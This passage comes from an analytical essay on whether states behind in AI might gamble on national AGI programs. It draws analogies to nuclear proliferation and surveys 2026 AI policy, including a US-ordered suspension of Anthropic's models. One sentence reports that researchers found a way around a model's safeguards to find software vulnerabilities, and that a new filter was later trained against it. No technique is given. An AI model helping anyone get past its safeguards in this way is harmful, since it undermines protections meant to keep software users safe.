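Sweden stopped pursuing a bomb mainly for domestic reasons. As a neutral country, it had no treaty promising protection, though it could hope for Western help if the Soviet Union attacked. Its scientists began studying a bomb in 1945, and with Sweden's own uranium and strong engineering industry, they had a good chance of building one. But the governing Social Democrats were divided on the issue, and a bomb would have competed with aircraft and other conventional weapons for money. The government postponed the decision for years while research continued,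 then signed the NPT in 1968. Dalton (2026) counts Sweden among the American allies and partners that considered building a bomb and shelved the idea.

Security guarantees don't explain every decision to forgo nuclear weapons. Sweden had a dangerous neighbor, no formal protector and the means to build them, but it decided that its money was better spent elsewhere.

### How doubt changes the choice

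A simple calculation shows why a cautious government might want its own weapons. Suppose being protected is worth 1 to a state and being undefended is worth 0. A national program has a 60% chance of success, roughly the historical average, and reduces the state's payoff by 0.10 whether or not it succeeds. The state's trust is the probability it assigns to its ally keeping a promise of protection.

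| Trust in the ally | Rely on the ally | Run a program and keep the ally | Run a program and lose the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

If the state can keep its ally, the program is worth building once trust in the ally falls below about 83%. If the ally would leave, trust has to fall below 50%. So at 70% trust, the state builds unless the ally credibly threatens to leave.

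A program that supplements an alliance also reduces risk, so it is a form of insurance, the opposite of gambling for resurrection. If a state has 70% trust in its ally, relying on the ally alone leaves a 30% chance of being undefended, and adding a program cuts this to 12%.

Leaders' words and actions mostly fit this picture. De Gaulle's question was about trust, and South Korea turned to nuclear weapons just after the troop cut. Narang cites Avery Goldstein's finding that China, too, sought the bomb largely because it had no reliable superpower guarantee. States that felt safe saw little point in building a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, who thought doing so there "would be stupid" because Brazil faced no threats.

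Doubt about an ally's protection doesn't always lead to a nuclear program, though. Donald Trump questioned American alliances throughout his first campaign and suggested that he might tolerate Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons. More than two years into his presidency, the EastWest Institute's *False Alarm?* found little sign of nuclear activity among American allies, perhaps because American troops were still stationed there. Dalton reports that some officials and analysts in Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing the merits of allied nuclear weapons.

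### Do guarantees reduce proliferation?

By a simple count, guarantees don't seem to work. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, found that 12 of 27 states under American protection (44%) explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Subtracting those 12 from Bleek's 31 leaves about 19 of the remaining 165 or so countries, or 12%. Protected states therefore look almost four times as likely to have explored or pursued nuclear weapons, though the comparison is rough because the two lists use different rules.

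The comparison is misleading because the United States mostly protected countries that faced serious threats, and many of them were rich enough to build nuclear weapons. Without protection, these countries might have wanted nuclear weapons even more. The 12 also include Britain, whose program began before NATO existed.

Statistical studies try to correct for such differences. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset that separates the stages of exploring, pursuing and acquiring a bomb. They used hazard models, which estimate how a country's circumstances affect its chance of reaching a stage in a given year, and found that states without a great power's guarantee were more likely to proliferate. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke produced another widely used set of measures in 2007. Gartzke and Kroenig describe how later researchers built on both, partly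 by improving the data on guarantees.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Bleek and Lorber combined statistics with a study of South Korea and concluded that security guarantees significantly reduce states' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. The effect could be statistically significant and still leave many protected states interested in nuclear weapons, and Gerzhoy's count suggests that it did.

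Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* examines each kind of security commitment separately. It finds strong evidence that stationing an ally's nuclear weapons on a state's territory reduces that state's motive to proliferate, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do.

Lanoszka reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about troops. When South Korea began its program, the United States had reduced only its troops there, not its nuclear weapons. Both findings could be right, because a government that has hosted 60,000 foreign troops for years may take them for granted but panic when a third of them leave. A comparison of states with and without troops could easily fail to show this. Allies also tend to station troops where the danger is greatest, which would make troops look less reassuring in such a comparison than they are.

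States have launched only 16 or 17 nuclear programs since the 1930s, so the way any of these studies treats two or three ambiguous cases could change its result. There is fairly good evidence that security guarantees help, but exact estimates of how much they help deserve little weight.

### Reassurance or pressure?

Protected states may also have given up on nuclear weapons because their protector threatened to withdraw its protection. Gerzhoy bases this argument on West Germany between 1954 and 1969. West Germany had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons that its own soldiers could physically access, but its leaders were still interested in a national bomb. Gerzhoy argues that they gave up only when the United States both threatened to abandon West Germany and promised to keep protecting it if they complied.

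Theories based only on security have trouble explaining this case. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that a state won't want nuclear weapons if a powerful ally faces all the same serious threats and can deal with them. The United States plainly shared West Germany's fear of the Soviet Union. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, prefers Gerzhoy's explanation that an insecure state always worries that a promise will not last, however strong it looks today.

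Lanoszka asks how a threat of abandonment could end an interest in nuclear weapons that fear of abandonment had caused. The table above suggests that the threat can work on a state with 70% trust in its protector, because that state has enough doubt to want insurance but still values the alliance more than a program alone. At 40% trust, the same threat fails because the state has less to lose. A protector that often makes such threats may also lower the trust they depend on, which is presumably why Gerzhoy thinks they must come with a promise.

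Lanoszka doubts that the United States ever clearly threatened to end its alliance with South Korea. He thinks economic pressure mattered more, and that it worked largely because South Korea's nuclear program was young and depended on foreign suppliers. Imports had grown from under 10% of the country's energy to more than 50% by the early 1970s, so it badly needed American reactors and fuel. France had less need of American technology, and the United States could not stop its nuclear program.

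### How often did programs succeed?

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans (2012) used Singh and Way's data, with a few changes, to trace 17 projects from the decision to build a bomb until success or abandonment. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, taking about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's was unresolved.

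The times behind the later average vary widely, as South Africa needed five years and North Korea 29. The programs labeled "failures" also differ. South Korea stopped under pressure, while in Libya inspectors found much of the imported equipment still in its packing crates.

Later nuclear projects struggled even though technology should have made them easier, and Hymans, in *Botching the Bomb*, blames bad management. Scientists on successful projects had considerable freedom, even in Stalin's Soviet Union, while many later projects relied on fear and political loyalty. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked an Iraqi scientist how long it would take to get the first centrifuge running. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one out of fear. He was given 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run.

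Another likely reason is that many of the most capable states chose not to build a bomb. West Germany, Japan and Sweden could probably have built one faster than Libya or Syria. The later record may therefore understate what a rich, well-run state could have achieved.

Ten of the 17 projects succeeded, so a nuclear program usually had a much better chance of success than the 5% in our AGI examples. The clearest exception is Iraq's crash program after its invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Facing war with a far stronger coalition, Iraq tried to make a bomb from reactor fuel it had bought for civilian use. This looks like gambling for resurrection, and Hymans reports that the program had badly stalled before the war ended. If he is right about management, desperation also lowers the chance of success, because frightened leaders set impossible deadlines and scientists stop telling them the truth.

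### Programs as bargaining chips

Some governments wanted a nuclear program partly for what they could get by giving it up. American intelligence noted in 1975 that several allies had used the threat of proliferation to seek concessions, according to *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018). At various times Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea asked for more military help and firmer commitments, and Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa.

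A state that bargains this way has to convince others that it will build a bomb if refused and that it won't if satisfied. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, finds that a partly developed program gives a state the most leverage. A state with only a research reactor can't frighten anyone, while one that has almost finished a weapon will struggle to convince others that it would stop. In the cases he studied (South Korea, Japan and North Korea), a program became useful for bargaining once the state could produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the explosive material for a bomb.

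Fuhrmann's *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) gives similar conditions for gaining leverage without building weapons. A state needs the means to make the explosive material, a credible reputation for restraint, and a dispute important enough to make its threat believable. He thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are particularly well placed.

Volpe (2023) writes that the tactic won some states concessions from superpowers but failed for many others. South Korea's program helped persuade the Ford administration to leave the remaining US troops in place, but it also brought threats against the country's energy supply. Carter's later reversal on withdrawing them owed a lot to opposition from his own officials, the military and Congress.

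It can also be hard to tell a bargaining chip from a real program. In 1974 Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said his country would not risk its economy on nuclear weapons if it had enough conventional ones. Five years later, American officials still thought Pakistan might stop short of a weapon if it were offered enough in return. Pakistan went on to build the bomb, perhaps because nobody offered enough or because its offer to stop was never sincere.

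Britain used its nuclear program to get back into a partnership that had shut it out, although it also wanted the bomb for its own sake. A state behind in AI might likewise hope to build a respectable national program and then negotiate a better share in a coalition. Volpe's middle range probably has an equivalent in AI, perhaps a large computing cluster and a team that has trained a model near the frontier. But a promise to stop would be harder to check than in the nuclear case, where inspectors can weigh plutonium, because a government could hide a copy of a trained model on a few disks.

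### Why AGI may be different

Britain first tested a nuclear bomb seven years after the United States, and France did so eight years after Britain. Both still got a deterrent, because a weapon that can destroy Moscow is just as useful to the third or fourth country that builds one. In an AGI race, however, the winner might leave nothing for those who finish later.

The difference matters even if latecomers get only a little. Suppose a close state can either accept a guaranteed 10% share of the prize or run its own program, which has a 60% chance of building AGI eventually but only a 5% chance of building it first. Ignore the program's cost. If only the first AGI has any value, the program is worth 0.05, half as much as the share. If a late AGI is worth a tenth of the prize, the program is worth 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.105, slightly more than the share. If a late AGI is worth half the prize,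 the program is worth about 0.33. A government that expects AGI to work like nuclear weapons therefore has a sensible reason to run its own program, even if it isn't desperate.

A nuclear program also has a fixed goal. A bomb built to a 1945 design can still destroy a city, but an AI system designed to match the leader's current one might be obsolete by the time it is ready. A state behind in AI has to keep spending to maintain useful systems as well as to catch up.

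Cost excludes many more states from developing frontier AI than from developing nuclear weapons. China built a bomb while it was extremely poor, and Iraq spent about $1 billion over ten years without managing to build one. Few governments could consider spending the $500 billion that Leicht estimated for frontier models, whatever their chances of success.

Finally, Britain and France never had to choose between a nuclear program and an alliance. They stayed in NATO while they built their weapons, so if they had failed, they would have lost money and time but probably not their protection. Forethought's ban on rival programs would put a member in roughly the position of West Germany or South Korea, whose protector demanded that they stop. Both did, though South Korea stopped reluctantly and not all at once.

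## What are states behind in AI doing now?

In late 2026, no state behind in AI is clearly gambling for resurrection. China, the only one close to the United States in AI, publicly emphasizes using AI throughout its economy. The others are far behind and spend much less than it would cost to compete, but it is hard to tell whether they don't want to gamble or can't afford to.

### The gap in models and money

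Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Both comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use, and the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

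The gap in spending is wider, but estimates vary a lot. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that private investment in American AI approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion reported for China. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state-directed money. The ratio for infrastructure spending is closer to three to one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites forecasts for 2025 of over $300 billion by American companies and nearly $100 billion in China. American spending has since grown quickly, and Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI.

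Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, but these shares are uncertain. In October 2025 the independent count they use put China's computing power at the equivalent of 231,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) gives an official capacity of 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, which would equal about two million H100s at the chip's nominal speed. Growth can explain part of the difference, and the independent count probably misses clusters that outsiders can't identify. China may therefore be less short of computing power than the 15% suggests, although a national total is little guide to how much one company could use to train a model.

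### What China says and funds

China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for the "full implementation" of AI Plus, an initiative to use AI across the economy, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). In October the industry ministry published a plan to bring AI development platforms to more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028 and create 100 flagship AI agent applications. The day before, the State Council, China's cabinet, had called for innovation driven by applications, as ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) reports. At a news conference in November, planning officials promised to deepen AI Plus through 2030 and said its purpose was to find new sources of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

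AGI has some place in Chinese policy. Beijing has an Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Zhu Songchun, sits on the country's main political advisory body. But when Zhu hosted a People's Daily program in October, he spoke about AI reaching every part of the economy and society. *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig 2026) draws a similar contrast between Silicon Valley's talk of catastrophe and Chinese leaders' interest in how AI can serve the Communist Party's program. Cowhig translates Chinese political writing and dislikes the doomsday talk, so he may be inclined to see this contrast.

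Chinese companies mostly follow the American leaders, reproducing new abilities within months and often at lower cost. Many let anyone download their models. One of their methods is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) cites an American official who said distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

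A new American rule could make it harder for Chinese developers to keep up. Since November 19, advanced AI chips have required a license if they go into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in such data centers abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

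### Is China making a high-variance bet?

China's public policy looks cautious. Fast following costs less than leading, and tools that help a factory or a software company are useful no matter who builds AGI first. The policy makes most sense if finishing second is tolerable. If China's leaders thought a three-month lag would end the country's independence, they would have little reason to prioritize 20,000 software companies.

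However, a government planning a secret sprint would not publish it in a five-year plan, and much of what it needed would look the same as AI Plus. Data centers can serve factories this year and train a frontier model the next. Revenue from widespread use can pay for research, and the state funding missing from the investment figures could include money for a sprint. China's leaders may also disagree. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes both great powers as internally split on whether the AI race will end in a military contest. A faction that expects one could have its own budget to prepare for it.

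The published evidence favors the cautious reading, partly because the sprint reading is compatible with almost any evidence. Signs of a sprint would include moving chips from paying customers to a single training effort, keeping the best models secret, or dropping safety tests to save time. Even a sprint might not be gambling for resurrection. A country three months behind has a reasonable chance of winning, so a big Chinese program could be an ordinary investment. China also has nuclear weapons, which give it less reason to see second place as ruin.

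Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that fast following stops working if the United States keeps the best models for its own government and a few privileged buyers. Without access to those models, followers could no longer distill them or even see what they were trying to match, while the United States would use them to speed up its own research. Fast following is therefore the opposite of gambling for resurrection, because it does well in most futures and very badly in one.

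The chip rule might change China's incentives. If it works, Chinese companies will fall further behind over the next year or two, and the race models suggest that a hostile state going from close behind to far behind is most dangerous just before it gives up. The rule resembles the 1941 oil embargo on Japan but puts much less pressure on China, because it requires licenses instead of stopping all supplies, and because China has its own chip industry. Leicht thinks the Trump administration has hesitated to restrict chip exports to China partly because it fears strengthening that industry.

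### The June 2026 cut-off

The middle powers, such as Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea, are much further behind. Abecassis and colleagues use an October 2025 count in which the six G7 members other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s between them, about a third of China's total and 7% of America's. Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, trails the American leaders. South Korea has done better than its size would suggest. Its science ministry, cited by Brookings, counted eight notable South Korean models released in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

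These countries depend on American companies for the best AI, and in June 2026 they learned how easily they could lose it. On June 9 the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defense. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both versions for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

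The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Some American organizations had regained access to Mythos a few days earlier, before foreign partners could use it again. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The government later withdrew that restriction too.

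The episode lasted less than three weeks and had little to do with foreign policy. Leicht describes America's allies as collateral damage of a domestic decision. That may worry them more than a deliberate sanction would, because they could not have prevented it by behaving differently. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to an earlier version of Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, but its promise gave them little protection once the US government disagreed.

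Politicians reacted angrily. Several called American control a "kill switch", according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AI capability was now the central question for national security. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cutting off foreign users was becoming normal and called for more European autonomy.

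Governments' actions were milder. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption from the ban and the United States refused. On June 17 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said France would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". The same day, he led talks with other G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies on giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, although France had at first opposed joining.

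When France doubted American protection in the 1950s, it built its own bomb. States behind in AI have responded very differently, partly because of the cost and partly because the United States restored access before most governments could have designed a program. A permanent cut-off would be a much better test of how these governments behave when they have little left to lose.

By the autumn, middle powers were building ties with each other as well as with American companies. In September Canada was promoting an AI alliance with Germany (Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). In November Canada signed a declaration on AI safety and security that other governments had joined, along with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere (Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety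 and security*). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) expresses a shared interest in advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all".

### Strategies that stop short of the frontier

Most advice to middle powers is against building frontier models alone. Advisers disagree on what to recommend instead, largely because they expect different futures.

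In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sort these futures by how fast the best AI improves and by the "frontier premium", or how much better the best AI is than open or cheap alternatives. This gives four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a small group develops AI that others can't easily copy, developers learn to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States then has the ability and a reason to restrict access. The threshold argument for gambling is strongest in this world, because cheap alternatives are poor and losers may get very little. Even here, Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that the best option for some middle powers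 is a position in the supply chain that gives the United States a reason not to cut them off.

They think this kind of leverage is valuable in almost every future and, like insurance, most valuable in the dangerous ones. A country that made an essential part for AI chips would earn money even if AGI never arrived. A solo AGI program that failed would provide neither leverage nor income.

Chatham House, whose four strategies also include specialization, discusses the costs of each:

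- **Specializing** requires a government to guess which products will matter. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, but nobody knows which company will be as important in the 2030s. Countries can also lose their best companies, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.
- **Aligning** with a superpower is fast and fairly cheap, but Chatham House calls it "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access.
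- **Pooling** sovereignty makes a group harder to bully. It works best among countries that trust each other, and even the EU will not become a frontier leader this way.
- **Hedging** between suppliers demands a lot of technical skill and may make all of them suspicious. Japan and Singapore are among the few countries well placed to do it.

After June, aligning with the United States looked riskier. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that it makes less and less sense for Britain to rely only on closeness to America. Forethought advises middle powers to help the United States beat China in return for continued access to frontier AI, but, like Chatham House, it also wants them to have an alternative to America.

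Brookings suggests "modular sovereignty", in which countries share the expensive parts of AI, such as large training runs, and each controls how it uses the results. These countries would focus on robots and industrial systems, where American companies are less dominant than in chatbots. China is already strong there, with 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the countries would avoid competing on price and instead target hospitals, power grids, railways and other buyers that care who controls the system. Governments could create the market by agreeing to buy from each other's companies.

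Such a plan still leaves its members dependent. Japan's Noetra project, supported by 44 companies and organizations, is developing AI for robots and factories, but its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The United States could also object to the plan. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that would forbid members of Pax Silica from joining "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter seems to be aimed at a rival Chinese organization, but Brookings notes that its wording could also cover a project by middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If it did, allies would face a choice like the one in Forethought's draft treaty, but without a promised share of AGI in return.

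Other writers doubt that building models should be the priority. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes a similar case for a partnership between Britain and Canada. In another essay, Leicht recommends deals in which a country hosts data centers in return for guaranteed access to American models. He would keep a company like Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies in case that access is cut off.

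That essay also warns against believing that such a company will reach the frontier. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion may keep waiting for results and put off the deals it needs, because admitting that the money was wasted would be embarrassing. The leader in Downs and Rocke's model similarly continues a failing war to avoid blame. The program Leicht describes is far too small to be a real gamble, but it can still stop a government from settling on good terms.

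### A $500 billion long shot for a coalition

Two proposals do aim for the frontier, and both depend on several countries working together. The more optimistic is a blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by the Paris Peace Forum in November 2025. It proposes that "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but not enough scale, combine their computing power, researchers and data. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A country has to pay such costs again with each generation of models. They think no single bridge power could keep paying them without something like a wartime economy, and very few could even then.

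Some of the blueprint's evidence is weak. It says that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes everyone who left for a job at an American company. It also expected five large European data centers, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027, but the European Commission did not open its tender until July 2026. Its projections may also be too low. The blueprint cites forecasts of clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028, and Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster.

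In *The Moonshot*, written just after the cut-off, Leicht breaks down his estimate of $500 billion over four years. More than half, $275–300 billion, would buy about three million advanced chips and put them in secure data centers. Another $80 billion would go toward maintaining political support, for example by subsidizing electricity and paying the regions that host data centers. Staff would cost about $65 billion, because the project would have to match American pay without offering valuable shares. Renting computers at the start and buying existing AI companies would cost $25 billion each, and most of the rest would go on electricity. Leicht calls these rough guesses. He thinks the project might release a frontier model in about two years if all went well.

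He says no single middle power could do this because, in his view, none could raise the money alone and only a committed bloc could resist American pressure. He thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, since he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. His proposal reverses our earlier examples, where the coalition offered a safe share and the state's own program was the long shot. Here the coalition is the long shot, and the safe choice is to stay out and buy American AI. Even if the coalition succeeded, each member would get only part of the prize.

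The two proposals differ most on what failure would leave behind. Abecassis and colleagues write that the investment is "not all-or-nothing". A partnership that missed the frontier would still leave trained researchers, good datasets and useful data centers. Leicht thinks it would leave only a "subsidy-chasing fast-follower". He argues that if the United States restricts access to the best AI, a model slightly behind it will not protect anybody, and if access stays open, importing is cheaper. He also wants the coalition to protect its chip supply by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines and materials from the United States. That threat would use up much of the leverage that members could otherwise use to bargain for access.

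The blueprint describes an investment that would keep decent value if it failed, while Leicht describes something close to a group gambling for resurrection. Leicht may be too gloomy about failure, because three million chips would still be worth something even if the project never caught up. But he is probably right that a half-funded version would be a poor response to the danger that justifies the project. He would build it only if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States proves unreliable, and he does not expect governments to agree, writing that "in the real world, none of this will happen."

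### What governments have actually paid for

Recent announcements sound ambitious, but the public money behind them is small compared with the cost of competing.

| Spending | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment by five American companies in 2026 | Over $700 billion | Under way, much of it for AI |
| Leicht's project | About $125 billion a year for four years | Proposal |
| EU "gigafactories", or large AI data centers | Up to €10 billion of public money | Tender opened in July 2026 |
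| Canada's stake in Cohere | Up to $1.6 billion, presumably Canadian | Announced in October 2026, payable in stages |
| Britain's sovereign AI initiative | £500 million | Announced |

The three government programs add up to roughly $13–14 billion, which is under 3% of what Leicht's project would cost. The five American companies invest about as much every week. The weekly comparison is a little unfair, because those companies also run AI for hundreds of millions of customers, which a research project would not need to do. The table doesn't list every government program, but adding others of this size would not change these comparisons much.

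The EU has announced larger sums. Its technology package of June 2026 aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, but that covers chips, cloud services and software as well as AI. Nolan reports that the European Commission has not confirmed how to finance it. For the gigafactories, the EU hopes that private companies will add at least €20 billion to €10 billion of public money. If the €30 billion is split equally among seven sites, each will get about $5 billion, slightly less than the blueprint's projected cost of a leading cluster in 2026. The leaders will have larger clusters by the time the sites open.

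Canada's investment in Cohere shows how a government can back a national AI company without risking everything on it. In *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office describes a commercial stake alongside private investors, including Nvidia. In return, Cohere will keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and spend at least $1.7 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030. The government will pay in stages and track the company's progress, so it can limit its losses. *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026) reports that the funding round could reach $7 billion. That is a lot for a start-up but far less than the leaders spend. The government's announcement is mostly about jobs, control of sensitive data and choice of supplier, and does not mention AGI.

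Britain's program is also spread out. StateUp's *Why National AI Capability Is a Coordination Challenge* (2026) mentions the £500 million initiative, and the Bennett School (2026) describes the government's Sovereign AI unit as being like a venture capital firm that backs a range of start-ups. Spreading the money reduces variance, whereas a state gambling for resurrection would want to concentrate it. The Bennett School also describes Vietnam's plan to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. A larger share would be useful whoever builds AGI.

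### Caution, incapacity or disbelief?

States far behind in AI are signing access deals and funding a few local companies, but not starting AGI programs. They may be cautious and prefer a modest, reliable position to a tiny chance of winning. But they would do the same if they wanted to gamble and couldn't, or if they didn't expect AGI soon and saw nothing to gamble for.

Incapacity is a good explanation for individual countries. Leicht's project would cost Canada more than 5% of its national output every year, and Germany about 2.5%. A frightened German government might find the money, but it would still need American chips and hundreds of researchers who already have very well-paid jobs.

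Lack of money is a less convincing explanation for a large group of states. The EU, Canada and Australia could cover the annual cost with about half a percent of their combined output. Brookings concludes that Europe's obstacles are political and legal rather than financial. Any change to the EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of every member state, and governments still compete over which country will host the computers and whose company will lead. The EU might relax its rules in an emergency, as it did when it borrowed jointly during the pandemic. It hasn't tried to do so for AI, which suggests that its members don't yet see AI as an emergency.

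This would make sense if governments don't believe in AGI, or at least don't think it is urgent. Leicht thinks they still regard the technology as a highly speculative bet. Some experts encourage them to stay calm. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, doubts that an all-out race is worthwhile if the gap in capability is only a few percentage points, and favors smaller, more efficient models. A government that agrees with her has no reason to gamble, so the fact that it isn't gambling doesn't show restraint.

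Precautions short of racing can help distinguish caution from disbelief. A government that expected AGI within a few years but didn't want to race would still take cheaper precautions, such as those Forethought recommends, or strengthen its position in the chip supply chain, while one that didn't believe in AGI would have little reason to hurry with either. The evidence is mixed. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have valuable positions in the supply chain, but they built most of them for commercial reasons long before anyone worried about AGI. Britain has set up an AI taskforce, and British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* urges it to concentrate on leverage, which suggests that this was not already settled. Winter-Levy and colleagues find that many governments "have yet to make serious moves of any kind", which looks more like disbelief or inattention than careful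 hedging.

The June cut-off doesn't settle the question, because it changed governments' views of American reliability but not necessarily their views of AGI. If they had already believed that frontier AI would decide their independence, losing access to it should have caused more than a search for exemptions. A sudden advance in AI that left America's reliability unchanged would be a clearer test. Cautious believers would have little reason to change course, but newly convinced governments might start to behave like the desperate states in the threshold argument. Governments' present calm is therefore weak evidence of what they would do once convinced.

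## Can a coalition make its share worth more than the gamble?

If governments do become convinced that AGI is near, a coalition that wants them to join will have to offer something better than a program of their own. The usual offer is a "guaranteed" share. Before AGI, the coalition wants its junior members' money, researchers and chipmaking equipment, but once it has built AGI, it may no longer need those members. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build its own army and stop anyone else from catching up. It could still choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

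In our first example, the coalition offered 10% of the prize and had a 40% chance of success, so joining was worth 0.04 and going solo was worth 0.03. Suppose the coalition has only a 50% chance of keeping its promise, and a broken promise leaves the state with nothing. Joining is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.02, so the state goes solo. It does so whenever it believes the chance that the coalition will keep its promise is below 75%.

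A desperate state cares more about the size of the share. Suppose again that it needs 0.20 of the prize to stay sovereign. An offer of 0.10 is useless to it even if the coalition always keeps its word. But an offer of 0.20 from a coalition that keeps its word half the time gives it a 20% chance of staying sovereign, four times the chance it has alone.

### Iran's tenth of a uranium plant

Iran once bought a 10% share in a joint nuclear project. In 1974 the Shah lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build Eurodif, a plant in France that would enrich uranium for five partner countries. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the loan would have let Iran buy 10% of the output. Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment in 1977 but never received any uranium.

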